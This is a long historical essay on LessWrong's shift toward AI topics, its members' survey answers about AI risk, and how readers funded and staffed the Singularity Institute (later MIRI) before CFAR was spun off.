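The team decided against moving AI to the Alignment Forum, a companion site for selected research on making AI safe. Arnold argued that the move would not change what people on LessWrong thought about. He also saw AI as one way to approach rationality, by asking how to build an optimally rational mind from scratch. The team instead tried to make the older material more visible. It put together a shorter introduction to the Sequences, commissioned a series of posts from CFAR's handbook, rotated notable essays through a slot on the front page, and limited random recommendations from the archive to posts on rationality and how the world works.

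In January 2023, *LW Filter Tags (Rationality/World Modeling now promoted in Latest Posts)* announced that posts tagged Rationality or World Modeling would rank as if they had 10 more karma points, but only for users who had not set their own filters. The boost lifted a rationality post with 5 points to the level of an AI post with 15, but made little difference to a post that already had 200. The announcement said LessWrong was "not defined by its interest in AI" and presented the boost as a reminder of the site's core values, but it also called much of the AI material valuable progress on what was arguably the world's most important problem.

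### The later site and the early one

The boost did not reverse the trend. In August 2026, GreaterWrong listed 20,017 posts with the AI tag, compared with 8,043 for World Modeling and 5,966 for Rationality. AI had more posts than the next three core tags combined. These totals cover the site's whole history, so they don't give AI's share for any one year. The 50 highest-scoring posts of 2025 in LessWrong's archive are a better guide to what recent members valued. Judging by their titles, at least 27 are about AI, and the true number is probably higher because several other titles don't make the subject clear.

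Members who remember both periods describe a similar change. In a thread on *sunwillrise's Shortform* that ran into 2025, sunwillrise (2024) complained that the site was now "mostly just AI". Gwern, who had been posting since 2009, replied that the old LessWrong had been a general-interest site for technical people, "closer to Hacker News than Alignment Forum". Members had talked about failed replications in psychology, obscure Russian drugs and new chapters of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, and felt they could because they expected AI to be more than 40 years away. Ruby, one of the site's administrators, disagreed that LessWrong had narrowed its scope, saying that the team had worked to keep it broad but many people had arrived because of AI or had since become interested in it.

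Gwern was recalling events more than a decade old, but post titles from 2011 and 2012 support his account. Their subjects include cryonics, nutrition, quantum physics, how doctors die and, in a post by Gwern himself, storing blood from umbilical cords. In LessWrong's early years AI was a large minority subject at most, except in weeks like Karnofsky's, when discussion of the institute dominated the comments. Readers who first found the site after April 2022 could easily assume that it had always been mainly about AI.

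## What members believed about AI risk

Members could argue about AI every week without thinking it very dangerous, so counts of posts and comments are a poor guide to their beliefs. The best evidence comes from surveys that Scott Alexander ran on the site. *Survey Results* (Alexander, 2009) reported answers from 166 people. He ran the survey again in late 2011 (1,090 respondents), late 2012 (1,195) and late 2013 (1,636).

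### Who answered

The surveys were online and voluntary, and respondents could skip questions. About half of those who answered in 2012 were lurkers, who read the site but had never posted or commented. In *2011 Survey Results*, Alexander could establish only that 519 of that year's respondents posted at all. The surveys therefore describe LessWrong's readers better than they describe the smaller group who wrote its posts and comments.

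The surveys also missed many of the site's writers. In 2012 a member counted 1,390 people who had each written at least ten comments, but only about 600 of that year's respondents had ever commented. The missing commenters had left the site or had not answered. Alexander also knew people close to the community who had not heard of the survey until he mentioned it. Such people probably worried about AI more than the average reader did, and if so, the surveys understate the concern at the community's centre.

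Respondents also reported how they had found LessWrong:

| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had been there since Overcoming Bias | 27.7% | 22.4% | 17.4% |
| Link on another blog | 23.8% | 23.5% | 22.8% |
| Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story | 18.0% | 22.1% | 24.4% |
| A friend | 11.1% | 12.4% | 14.7% |

By 2013, more respondents had come to LessWrong from the Harry Potter story than from Overcoming Bias. Of the 134 people who named a blog or website in 2011, 18 had come from Common Sense Atheism and 11 from Hacker News, a site popular with programmers. Alexander's 2013 list of every site that more than one respondent had come from does not include the institute's. Few readers seem to have come to LessWrong from the institute. This is consistent with the charge that LessWrong was a gateway to the institute, but the same would be true of any popular blog whose author worked for a little-known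 charity.

### The likeliest disaster

From 2011 Alexander asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before the year 2100. Respondents could pick one.

| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioengineered pandemic | 17.8% | 23.0% | 22.8% |
| Unfriendly AI | 16.5% | 13.5% | 14.2% |
| Nuclear war | 13.9% | 13.1% | 12.8% |
| Environmental collapse | 13.3% | 14.5% | 15.3% |
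| Economic or political collapse | 12.3% | 11.6% | 10.7% |
| Natural pandemic | 8.2% | 8.4% | 8.8% |
| Nanotechnology | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Asteroid | 4.2% | 3.6% | 3.9% |

These are shares of everyone who took the survey. Excluding people who skipped the question raises AI's share by one or two percentage points each year. AI ranked second in 2011 and third in 2012 and 2013, behind environmental collapse. The two kinds of pandemic together had more than twice AI's share in both of those later years. The 2012 result surprised one reader, who wondered whether the community was discussing the wrong risks.

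The 2011 figures also put a limit on how many of Yudkowsky's keenest readers can have chosen AI. That year 420 respondents had read about three quarters of the Sequences or more, and 180 respondents of all kinds chose unfriendly AI. Even if every one of those 180 had been a keen reader, they would have made up only

180 / 420 ≈ 43%

of the keen readers. So at least 57% of the people who had read most of the Sequences did not name AI as the likeliest disaster. The true figure must be higher, since some of the 180 had surely read less.

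One commenter thought this looked bad for the Singularity Institute, and asked whether the issue was too hard to grasp, the institute had explained it badly, or the crowd was right. Another found it ironic that people would have called it groupthink if 83.5% had chosen AI. A third had expected LessWrong's members to exaggerate the danger from AI, given the site's origins, and now thought this less likely.

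Concern about AI was about as common among respondents who worked with computers as among respondents overall. A member later calculated from the survey data, apparently for 2012, that 14.4% of respondents in computing chose AI and 23.7% chose an engineered pandemic. Both figures are within a percentage point of those for all respondents.

Alexander reported no answers from 2009 about the most likely disaster. He asked whether people preferred Yudkowsky's or Hanson's view of the Singularity, and 85 people, about half of all respondents, sided with Yudkowsky, out of 114 who had an opinion. A person could agree with Yudkowsky about how a Singularity would go and still doubt that it would come soon or before some other catastrophe.

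### What the question left out

Respondents in 2011 pointed out in several ways that someone could think a pandemic was more likely than an AI disaster and still think AI was the best cause to support.

One observed that the question was about probability, and a person might think AI half as likely as nuclear war but a thousand times as bad. Another wanted to consider how much anyone could do about each danger, and how much money and competent effort it was already attracting. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that an engineered pandemic has a 4% chance of killing nearly everyone and unfriendly AI a 2% chance. Plenty of governments already work on disease, so a donation there removes only a millionth of the risk. Hardly anybody works on AI, so the same donation removes a hundred-thousandth of that risk. The reductions are

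- pandemic: 0.04 × 0.000001 = 0.00000004
- AI: 0.02 × 0.00001 = 0.0000002

The donation to AI work does five times as much good, even though the donor would have ticked "pandemic" on the survey. This result depends on the guess that money goes ten times further on AI, the kind of claim that Karnofsky doubted.

Other respondents thought Friendly AI might be valuable as protection against dangers besides AI. On this view, if another disaster was going to kill everyone in 2100 and only a Friendly AI could prevent it, building one would be the most urgent task in the world, even though AI was not the most likely cause of extinction. Someone else replied that many of the other dangers could strike within 10 or 20 years, while Friendly AI might take 50, so people also had to work on those dangers directly.

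A person who expected powerful AI in the 22nd century had no reason to choose AI, however dangerous they thought it would be. One commenter gave 2350 as the year of the Singularity but thought it less than 50% likely to happen at all.

The 90% threshold may also have affected people's answers. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008) reports an informal survey of participants at a conference on catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008, who estimated the chances of various disasters before 2100. The median estimates for a disaster that killed at least a billion people were 5% for superintelligent AI and 10% for an engineered pandemic. For human extinction, they were 5% for AI and 2% for a pandemic. The participants apparently thought that an AI that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone, whereas a pandemic would leave survivors. Alexander's threshold fell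 between these two, so someone who agreed with the Oxford participants could have answered either AI or a pandemic.

Choosing AI did not mean supporting the institute, either. At least three quarters of those who answered a 2012 question about donations to the institute or CFAR had given nothing. *Survey*, a questionnaire about AI risk posted on LessWrong in June 2011, was better at separating these matters. It had questions on the chance that badly designed AI would cause extinction, how quickly a human-level AI might become superhuman, which existential risk mattered most to the respondent's own goals, and, separately, how much more money the institute needed, if any. Alexander's surveys had many more respondents but reduced all this to a single choice.

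### Involvement and belief

A commenter on the 2011 results tested whether the people most involved in LessWrong had different beliefs from the rest. The commenter combined karma, time in the community and how much of the Sequences a person had read into a single score, and compared it with the answers of the 822 respondents who had answered at least one probability question and had written their answers as percentages.

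The more involved respondents were more likely to choose unfriendly AI as the greatest danger. They also expected the Singularity sooner and thought humanity less likely to reach 2100 without a catastrophe. All these differences were statistically significant at the 1% level, but the commenter did not report how large they were. With over 800 people, even a fairly modest difference could reach that level.

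Involved members were also more libertarian. This difference came almost entirely from how long people had been in the community, and it disappeared when the score used only karma and reading. The commenter guessed that LessWrong had not made anyone libertarian, because its oldest members had come from Overcoming Bias, a fairly libertarian blog, and later arrivals from elsewhere. The result for AI remained when the score used only karma and reading, so the views of the site's first readers cannot fully explain it.

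Alexander's report on the 2013 survey appears to contradict this. He concluded that time in the community and time spent on the site were "not correlated with anything particularly interesting", which suggested that neither changed people's views. But his analysis covered only questions with numerical answers, so it left out the choice of likeliest disaster, which is a category. It also left out reading of the Sequences.

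The analysis also listed only correlations with less than a one in a thousand probability of arising by chance. With about 1,400 answers, a correlation had to reach roughly 0.09 to be listed. A correlation that small accounts for less than 1% of the variation in people's answers, so the 2013 result is decent evidence that time on LessWrong had little straightforward relation to, for example, how likely members thought a catastrophe was. It doesn't show whether experienced members were more likely to fear AI in particular.

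The surveys are more informative about two other beliefs that Yudkowsky had promoted. If members were absorbing his opinions, they were doing so unevenly. He had argued at length for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, and longer-standing members were more likely to accept it in 2009, 2011 and 2012. He also favoured cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. In 2009 longer-standing members were more likely to think it would work. In 2011 the more involved members were less likely to think so, although more of them had signed up for it. In 2012 Alexander found no effect of time in the community.

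### Persuasion or selective staying

If involved members really were more worried about AI, a survey taken at one time cannot show why. LessWrong may have persuaded them, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to stay.

Imagine two forums that each attract 1,000 new readers, 100 of whom already think AI is the most likely disaster. Each forum keeps 200 readers for a year. On the first forum, opinions about AI don't affect who stays, so 20 of the 200 already believed this when they joined, and the essays convince 20 more. On the second forum, the essays convince nobody, but believers like the place better, so 40 of the 100 believers stay and only 160 of the other 900 do.

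| | Persuasion | Selective staying |
|---|---|---|
| Believers among 1,000 newcomers | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| Believers among the 200 who stay, on arrival | 20 (10%) | 40 (20%) |
| Believers among the same 200, a year later | 40 (20%) | 40 (20%) |
| Minds changed | 20 | 0 |

If another 1,000 similar newcomers then join each forum, a survey of either one will find that a tenth of the newcomers and a fifth of the veterans are believers. To tell the forums apart, one has to know what the veterans thought when they joined.

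LessWrong's readers came and went quickly, so those who stayed could have differed considerably from those who left. Alexander estimated that about 500 of the 2012 respondents had taken the 2011 survey, so more than half of the 2011 respondents did not answer again. Some had just missed the survey, but many had presumably lost interest. Among the 2012 respondents, people who had published main posts were much more likely than lurkers to have taken the 2011 survey.

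The involvement score had two further weaknesses. Someone who already cared about AI had more reason to finish a million words by the most prominent writer on the subject, so the belief could have led to the reading. And if members voted for comments they agreed with, a believer could earn a lot of karma without changing their mind.

Of the respondents in 2013, 638 had taken an earlier survey. If they had used the same private code each time, Alexander could have compared their old answers with their new ones, but his published results compare only the totals for each year. The earlier answers of people who left would also have helped. If they had started with the same opinions as those who stayed, their leaving would be a poor explanation for any later difference.

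Following individual members would still not show what had changed their minds, since they also read newspapers and talked to friends. Showing that would require an experiment that randomly assigned people to read either the essays or something else. Alexander tried to measure persuasion about AI more directly in 2016 on his later blog, Slate Star Codex. In the comments on *AI Persuasion Followup Survey* (2016), a reader advised against asking certain people not to take part, because some would take part anyway. The reader recommended asking everyone early on whether they had taken the earlier survey, with an option to say they did not remember.

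An experiment on essays would not measure the effect of years in a community. The organiser of LessWrong's more recent surveys faced this problem when trying to find out whether the site made people more rational. Members of a push-up club can probably do more push-ups than other people, the organiser wrote, but people who like push-ups are also more likely to join and stay. Nobody can realistically pay a random group to spend six years on LessWrong to see how they change.

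A million words of argument probably convinced some readers, and people who found the subject gripping were probably more likely to stay than people who found it silly. But the surveys don't measure how much of the difference came from each process. Critics who cite the 2011 correlation as proof that LessWrong converted its readers are therefore claiming more than the data can support, as are defenders who cite the 2013 report as proof that it did not.

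### Later surveys

The published results for 2023 and 2024 do not include the question about the most likely disaster, so readers have to judge more recent opinion from other answers. Members' predictions of when the Singularity will happen have changed the most.

| | 2009 | 2011 | 2013 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 166 | 1,090 | 1,636 | 558 | 279 |
| Median year of the Singularity | 2067 | 2080 | 2089 | 2040 | 2040 |
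| Respondents working in or studying AI | – | 3.9% | 2.9% | 15.6% | 15.4% |

The date when respondents expected the Singularity moved about two decades later during LessWrong's early years, then almost half a century earlier. About a quarter of those who gave a date in 2013 expected it by 2060, compared with about three quarters in 2024. Far fewer respondents now expect the Singularity after 2100, which weakens one reason not to choose AI as the most likely disaster before then.

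Members also appear to have become more pessimistic in general. Their average estimate of the chance that a catastrophe of any kind would kill most of humanity before 2100 was 27% in 2009, 32% in 2011, 27% in 2013 and about 39% in 2024. The comparison with 2024 is rough because the organiser had corrected a confusing label on the question by then.

In 2024 just over half of those who answered considered themselves at least partly members of the AI alignment community, meaning people interested in making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. A year earlier, respondents rated whether it was good for the world that LessWrong had become so heavily devoted to AI alignment, and the average was 6.7 on a scale from 1 (no) to 10 (yes).

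The later samples are much smaller, which limits comparisons with the early ones. *2014 Survey Results* reports 1,503 respondents, more than five times as many as in 2024. The people who still answer also tend to be unusually active on the site. Another survey opened in December 2025, but LessWrong's *Surveys* lists no results for it.

Persuasion, selective staying or outside events could each explain the later figures as well. AI improved enormously between 2013 and 2024, so a member who had never read the Sequences might reasonably have moved their forecast to an earlier date. The share of respondents working in or studying AI also rose about fivefold, and many of them presumably had views on the subject before they came to LessWrong.

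## Money and staff drawn from the site

Only about one survey respondent in seven named AI as the most likely disaster, but the Singularity Institute was so small that a few dozen committed readers could make a large difference to it. The institute asked readers for money on LessWrong every winter from 2010 to 2012 and also looked for staff there.

### The Tallinn-Evans challenge

In December 2010 the institute opened a matching challenge. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype founder who had gone looking for a rebuttal to the institute's ideas, and Edwin Evans, the head of a mobile app company, would match every gift made by 20 January 2011, up to a total of $125,000. *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010), which now carries the institute's later name, MIRI, addressed people interested in "optimal philanthropy", a phrase the institute had also used when it described LessWrong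 to the tax authorities.

A member called Kaj copied the announcement to LessWrong under the title *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, adding that the institute was finally getting its papers written and that readers should give it the money to continue. Kaj disclosed having been a Visiting Fellow at the institute that year.

Readers began to announce their gifts in the comments. Rain, who had defended the institute under Kruel's post, gave $2,700, the entire balance of a bank account, and later another $850. Somebody else wrote a cheque for $13,200. A student gave $100, and another donor put off buying a new laptop.

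Other members voted these comments up, and one joked that the institute had found a way to make money from LessWrong by selling karma. Somebody calculated that a gift of £300, then about $450, had earned 14 points, or roughly $32 a point. At that rate the cheque for $13,200 would have earned more than 400 points, but it had only 5 when a reader checked. A donor who gave $100 and pretended to abhor the institute had 15. Members apparently rewarded people for giving, or for being funny, with little regard to the amount.

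Karma was therefore a poor reason to give a large sum, but the public announcements may still have encouraged other people to give. One member told Rain that the comment had used half a dozen factors of influence, and that they could feel some of them working. Another was uncomfortable when somebody mentioned a small donation and got a reply that seemed to imply he should have given more.

Rain's gift also started an argument about whether it was rational to empty a bank account for the institute. Rain had other savings, a secure job and family who would help in an emergency. Someone asked about an imaginary donor, John, who had a reliable income and an overdraft but none of Rain's other safeguards, and who still had up to a 3 per cent chance of losing his job. A defender of the gift gave it a value of 27 units, and gave minus 300 to the outcome in which John made the gift and then fell into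 hardship. The expected value of giving was then

0.97 × 27 − 0.03 × 300 = 17.19,

compared with 0.97 for keeping the money. The critic replied that most people would consider eviction and ruined credit far worse than that. With a 3 per cent risk, giving stops being worthwhile once the hardship is about 32 times as bad as the gift is good. The critic also pointed out that a ruined donor can't give again, so even someone who cared only about the institute should build up an emergency fund first. Multiplying had led one reader to recommend giving everything, but another used the same method to recommend caution.

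### How much came from the thread

On 31 December a reader who had just given $1,370 compared the thread with the progress bar on the institute's website. The bar had stood at $8,500 before that gift, and the reader estimated that donors had announced about $6,700 of it, or 79 per cent, on LessWrong. That share may overstate the site's importance as a source of money, because $8,500 was less than 7 per cent of the target and LessWrong's regulars were probably among the first to hear of the drive.

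The sums that donors mentioned in the thread add up to at least $27,000, a little over a fifth of the drive's $125,000. Nearly half of that $27,000 came from the one large cheque. The total converts foreign currencies roughly and counts one gift of "1,000 units of caring" as dollars. Readers' true share was probably higher, because some donors gave no figure and others must have read the thread and given without commenting.

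In January, MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011) announced that donors had given the full $125,000 and that matching funds brought the total to $250,000.

Not all of this was new money. Some donors in the thread already gave every month or every year, and one had made an annual gift a few days before the challenge opened and regretted the timing. That donor brought forward the next year's gift of at least $1,000 to have it matched. Another commenter assumed that Tallinn and Evans wanted people to use their match, so there was nothing to gain by trying to outwit it. But if the two would have given the $125,000 anyway, other people's donations brought in no extra money from them, and the announcement did not address this.

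More small gifts would also let the institute accept more from its biggest supporters, according to a comment in the thread. An American charity must get enough of its support from the general public to keep its status as a public charity, and the institute was running short.

### The drives of 2011 and 2012

The institute held two drives a year after that.

| Drive | Goal | Progress or result |
|---|---|---|
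| Tallinn-Evans, December 2010 to January 2011 | $125,000, matched | Met; $250,000 in all |
| Summer 2011 | $125,000, matched | Met on 29 August; $250,000 in all |
| Winter 2011–12 | $100,000 | About a fifth raised when the appeal appeared on LessWrong |
| Summer 2012 | $150,000, matched | Met on 29 July; $300,000 in all |
| Winter 2012–13 | $115,000, matched | Deadline moved from 5 to 20 January |

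The institute had already raised $100,000 in an earlier drive, the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge, according to a notice in MIRI's news archive. It published its appeals on its own website as well as on LessWrong, and Kaj had asked readers to "like" the Tallinn-Evans page on Facebook.

Donors met the goal of the 2011 summer drive two days early, as MIRI's *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success!* (2011) reported. A year later, when the 2012 drive had raised $70,000, LessWrong carried a reminder, *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012). The remaining $80,000 arrived by about six in the evening on 29 July, according to Muehlhauser's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012). The reminder may have helped, but donors to any charity tend to give just before a deadline.

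Muehlhauser gave the only estimate of how much money the rationality work brought in. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011), he credited Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story with perhaps a quarter or a fifth of the money raised in the summer 2011 drive. That would be $50,000 to $62,500 if he meant the whole $250,000, or half as much if he meant only the $125,000 that the drive's backers matched. He did not explain how he reached the estimate, but he said he had not expected the story to succeed, so he was probably not defending an earlier opinion.

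The winter drive of 2011 started slowly, and Louie Helm, the institute's director of development, appealed for donations on LessWrong in *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011). The money was to pay for a new website, research papers and a bigger Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, according to MIRI's *2011 Machine Intelligence Research Institute Winter Fundraiser* (2011).

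Readers had some reason to ask whether the institute needed the money. In February 2011, a few weeks after the Tallinn-Evans challenge closed, its staff had told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more funding, although they liked to keep a surplus in case they met someone they wanted to hire. In the comments on Helm's appeal, someone, apparently Muehlhauser, called those answers problematic and pointed to the strategic plan the institute had published since.

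### What the surveys imply

Alexander's surveys give a broader estimate, because they asked respondents how much they gave each year to the institute or CFAR. In 2012, 961 people answered, and the mean was $309.30. Together they reported

961 × $309.30 ≈ $297,000.

At least three quarters of the respondents gave nothing, so the money came from at most 240 people. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers were spread, was $3,921, nearly 13 times the mean. This means that a few people gave most of the money.

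To see how few, suppose that *k* people had given equal sums and everybody else nothing. With *n* answers, a mean of *m* and a standard deviation of *s*,

*k* = *n* / (1 + (*s*/*m*)²) = 961 / (1 + (3,921/309.30)²) ≈ 5.9.

The total was therefore as concentrated as if about six people had given roughly $50,000 each, although more than six people gave, and in unequal amounts. The largest gift must have been at least $50,000, because smaller gifts could not have produced both this total and this spread. It can't have been more than about $122,000, because a larger gift would by itself have made the spread wider.

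The 2013 answers, from 1,191 people, are very similar.

| | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gift | $309.30 | $307.18 |
| Standard deviation | $3,921 | $4,205.37 |
| Total reported | $297,000 | $366,000 |
| Number of equal donors with the same concentration | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Smallest possible value of the largest gift | $50,000 | $58,000 |
| Largest possible value of the largest gift | $122,000 | $146,000 |

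Nobody checked these answers, and those from 2012 seem inconsistent. One respondent reported giving at least $50,000 to the institute or CFAR, but the spread of answers to a separate question about yearly charitable giving implies that nobody reported more than about $38,000 there. The respondent may have skipped that question, left the gift out of their answer, mistyped a number or made one up. Without this reported gift, the 2012 total would be between $175,000 and $247,000.

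In 2013 self-described effective altruists gave the institute or CFAR an average of $800, compared with $53 for everyone else. They made up about a third of those who reported their charitable giving, and the averages imply they supplied nearly nine tenths of the money. Yudkowsky had hoped that other causes would recruit on LessWrong alongside his own, but the members of the one large movement that did so were also the institute's best supporters there. The difference in averages is weak evidence of what a typical effective altruist gave, because a single gift of $58,000 would raise the group's average by about $140.

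Respondents in 2013 reported giving about $1.45 million to charity. The institute and CFAR received a quarter of respondents' donations, or a fifth if respondents left gifts to those two out of their general figure. Among charities concerned with existential risk, though, the institute and CFAR received nearly all the money. Respondents gave the others about $7,300 in all, or one dollar for every fifty that went to those two.

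### The institute's accounts

The institute's tax filings show how much these sums mattered to it. The figures below come from *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, part of a database of charities' filings kept by ProPublica, an American news organisation.

| | Revenue | Contributions | Programme income | Sales of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $0 |
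| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $0 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $332,324 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $1,329,419 | $1,203 | $365,806 |

Programme income came mainly from tickets and sponsorship for the Singularity Summit, and almost disappeared in 2013, after Singularity University bought the conference. The sale probably accounts for at least some of the money from assets, so contributions are the better figure to compare with the surveys.

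The gifts that respondents reported equal 30 per cent of the institute's contributions in 2012 and 28 per cent in 2013. Both percentages are rough, partly because the reported gifts may include money for CFAR. In the summer 2012 drive, the institute let donors earmark gifts for CFAR, which was still part of the institute (MIRI 2012). CFAR was separate by the end of that year, and gifts made directly to it would not appear in the institute's accounts. If a third of the gifts reported for 2013 went to CFAR, respondents' share of the institute's contributions would fall from 28 to about 18 per cent.

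Other errors make the estimate too low. In 2012, 234 respondents skipped the question about the institute, and many active members did not take the survey. Rain alone had been covering more than 3 per cent of the institute's costs, so a few missing donors like Rain would raise the estimate noticeably. A fair guess is that LessWrong's readers supplied between a fifth and a third of the institute's contributions in these years.

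The institute had big donors before LessWrong existed. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a member's review of its tax filings, lists 2007 gifts of $125,000 from Peter Thiel, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. The member had expected the institute to live on small gifts from futurists and "small scale rationalists", and admitted to having been badly wrong. Thiel gave $250,000 in the year before Karnofsky's interview, which equals about a third of the contributions for 2010. Thiel, an investor who had supported the institute since 2006, was thus about as important to its funding as all the survey's respondents were two years later.

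Tallinn's connection to the site is less clear. In his statement for the 2010 challenge, he said he had found no organisation on his side of the planet that took the problem as seriously. He mentioned neither LessWrong nor rationality, but the statement was short and focused on why AI matters. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* later listed him, Evans and the Thiel Foundation among the institute's largest donors since 2000, each having given at least $500,000. The list also includes Open Philanthropy, which has roots in Karnofsky's GiveWell, although Karnofsky had earlier advised people not to donate to the institute.

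It is hard to tell how much of the money that readers gave was given because of LessWrong. Rationality training drew in the member who examined the filings, through a pledge to pay for somebody's place at a short "boot camp" run by the institute. After reading the accounts, the member decided to give more than the pledge. This is what critics meant by a gateway. But the member was already worried about existential risk and had signed up for cryonics, and might have found the institute by another route. The member also checked the institute's accounts before giving and published the findings, including its reliance on a few rich people and the theft of 2009.

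### Visiting Fellows

The institute also recruited people through LessWrong. It had started a summer intern programme in 2008, before the site opened, but LessWrong gave it a much better place to advertise. In late 2009 Anna Salamon posted the *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*. She reported that 15 "Less Wrongers" had spent the previous summer together in a big house in Santa Clara, working on projects to reduce existential risk. The institute would now take people throughout the year, offering room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but no other pay.

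Salamon wanted people who got things done, aspired to rationality and cared passionately about existential risk. She was recruiting to build an organisation, so brilliance at mathematics or philosophy was only one of many extra qualifications, along with management experience, legal training, web design skills and being unlike the typical LessWrong user.

The suggested projects included decision theory, academic papers on AI risk, and "improving the LW wiki, and/or writing good LW posts". Some of the fellows who came to the institute through LessWrong later wrote for the site. Kaj also raised money there, posting the Tallinn-Evans appeal a few months after leaving the programme.

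Salamon urged hesitant readers to apply anyway, writing that such timidity "destroys the world, by failing to save it". This is a heavy thing to tell people who doubt their abilities, but she was responding to a real obstacle. Several commenters had concluded from an old document of Yudkowsky's, about the programmers who would build a Friendly AI, that the institute wanted anyone short of genius only as a donor. Yudkowsky explained that the document did not apply to other work at the institute and needed updating, and admitted that Salamon and her colleagues could cooperate with a wider range of people than he could.

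Salamon said in the comments that nineteen people had emailed so far. A software developer from Sweden, who had already been through the programme, had spent five weeks of his holiday there in 2009, working on the Summit's website, a forecasting project and some papers. He then returned to look for a programming job nearby, so that he could donate part of his pay and keep helping with projects. He mainly regretted having read the site for so long before getting in touch. Another former intern had come back as a volunteer to write academic papers.

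In early 2011 the programme cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year. The staff said it had almost paid for itself in donations, which would imply a considerable sum if costs had been similar all along. But they gave no figure and did not make clear whether the fellows had donated themselves or had persuaded others to.

### From reader to executive director

Muehlhauser is the clearest case of someone who joined the institute's staff through LessWrong. He was already interested in rationality when he found the site and the institute. In March 2011, before he held any position there, he wrote a LessWrong post on how the institute could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals. He was living in Los Angeles and assumed he was not special enough even to be an unpaid Visiting Fellow, until Helm called him on Skype and talked him into applying.

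He moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in April. There he changed his mind about journals, deciding that they took too much time for too few readers. He also spent more than a hundred hours helping to write the institute's first strategic plan. The institute hired him as a researcher at the end of the summer and made him executive director later that year, within nine months of his first contact with it. Hours after his appointment, he asked LessWrong's users for questions, and he answered some on video.

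One user asked whether having a former intern as director would make the institute look bad. Muehlhauser replied that people there did not have to "pay their dues", and that the leadership would put anybody competent and committed where they could do the most good. An outsider might reasonably have been less impressed, since an organisation that could promote someone so quickly was short of managers, and it had chosen one of its own supporters. But Muehlhauser's later list of improvements to the accounts, donor records and planning suggests that the choice worked out well.

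Two others joined the paid staff at about the same time as he did. Helm became director of development after a longer period as a volunteer, and Carl Shulman, who had defended the institute's reputation in the argument with multifoliaterose, became a researcher. Both were active on LessWrong, but that does not show they found the institute there. Shulman had probably known of the institute before the site opened, since he presented a paper for it at a European conference only a few months afterward, in July 2009.

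The surviving records allow only a rough count of the staff at the start of 2012.

| Person | Work at the institute | Route to it |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Research and writing | Founded it in 2000 |
| Anna Salamon | Research and recruitment | Already working there in LessWrong's first year |
| Amy Willey | Chief operating officer | Not recorded |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Executive director | LessWrong, then a fellowship |
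| Louie Helm | Director of development | Volunteer; first contact not recorded |
| Carl Shulman | Researcher | Volunteer; probably before LessWrong |

If Salamon and Willey had both stayed on since the previous February, between one and four of these six came through the site. The list probably leaves out people who joined later in 2012. The institute spent $27,083 on wages for non-executive staff in 2011 and $188,729 in 2012, and a full year's pay for Helm and Shulman probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

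According to a comment on LessWrong, Yudkowsky blogged partly to recruit a research team. By the end of 2011, the institute had gained a director, volunteers and a good part of its income through the site, but Yudkowsky still had no such team, and the institute had not yet found the mathematicians he most wanted. Muehlhauser said in his video that his own promotion had left the institute short of a researcher, and estimated that 30 to 40 papers had yet to be written up. He asked mathematicians and computer scientists to get in touch, and gave his email address several times.

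## Attempts to separate rationality work from the AI mission

In early 2011, one member asked for LessWrong to separate from the Singularity Institute. The institute kept the site, but in 2012 it handed its rationality teaching to a new charity, CFAR. This was a fair test of whether people valued rationality for its own sake, since if they did, CFAR should have been able to find teachers, pupils and money without the AI cause. Failing the test would prove less than passing it, though, because an activity that people value for its own sake can still depend on patrons, some of whom have other purposes, as opera does.

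### The spin-off

The institute ran a Rationality Minicamp from 28 May to 4 June 2011 and a longer Rationality Boot Camp from mid-June to August. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* dates the articles of incorporation of a separate charity, at first named the Feynman Foundation, to 18 July, during the boot camp. The institute's strategic plan, updated that August, included encouraging a new organisation to teach rationality as the camps had. An early staff member recalled that by the start of 2012 the plan was to assemble a team, rely on the institute for some months and then become independent. So the institute planned to give up the workshops almost as soon as it began them, well before Karnofsky publicly complained that rationality training was taking up its staff's time.

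The separation let the institute concentrate on AI and let people pay for rationality training without funding AI research. CFAR's main product was a residential workshop that lasted about four and a half days and cost $3,900. According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, the workshops aimed to help people avoid known biases, form better mental habits and make better decisions. These aims don't require an interest in AI, and neither does "double crux", one of the techniques CFAR spread, in which two people who disagree look for a fact that would change both their minds.

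EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* names Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch as the founders. Salamon, who had worked at the institute since 2008, became interested in teaching because Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. In 2011 she volunteered to work out how to overcome that. Galef and Smith, by contrast, joined in 2012 intending to build an organisation that favoured no cause. Salamon later wrote that she had handled this difference badly, and attributed this to poor planning rather than scheming.

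### What the institute gave up and what it kept

By the time the institute renamed itself MIRI in January 2013, it had parted with its workshops and was giving up the Singularity Summit, which left mainly research. Joshua Fox, a supporter, conceded that people now used the old name for accelerating technology in general.

According to the accounts, contributions rose by about $323,000 in 2013, more than replacing the lost programme income. Some donors had said they gave mainly because they liked the Sequences and the camps, but donors as a group were evidently willing to pay for AI research without a conference or a course attached.

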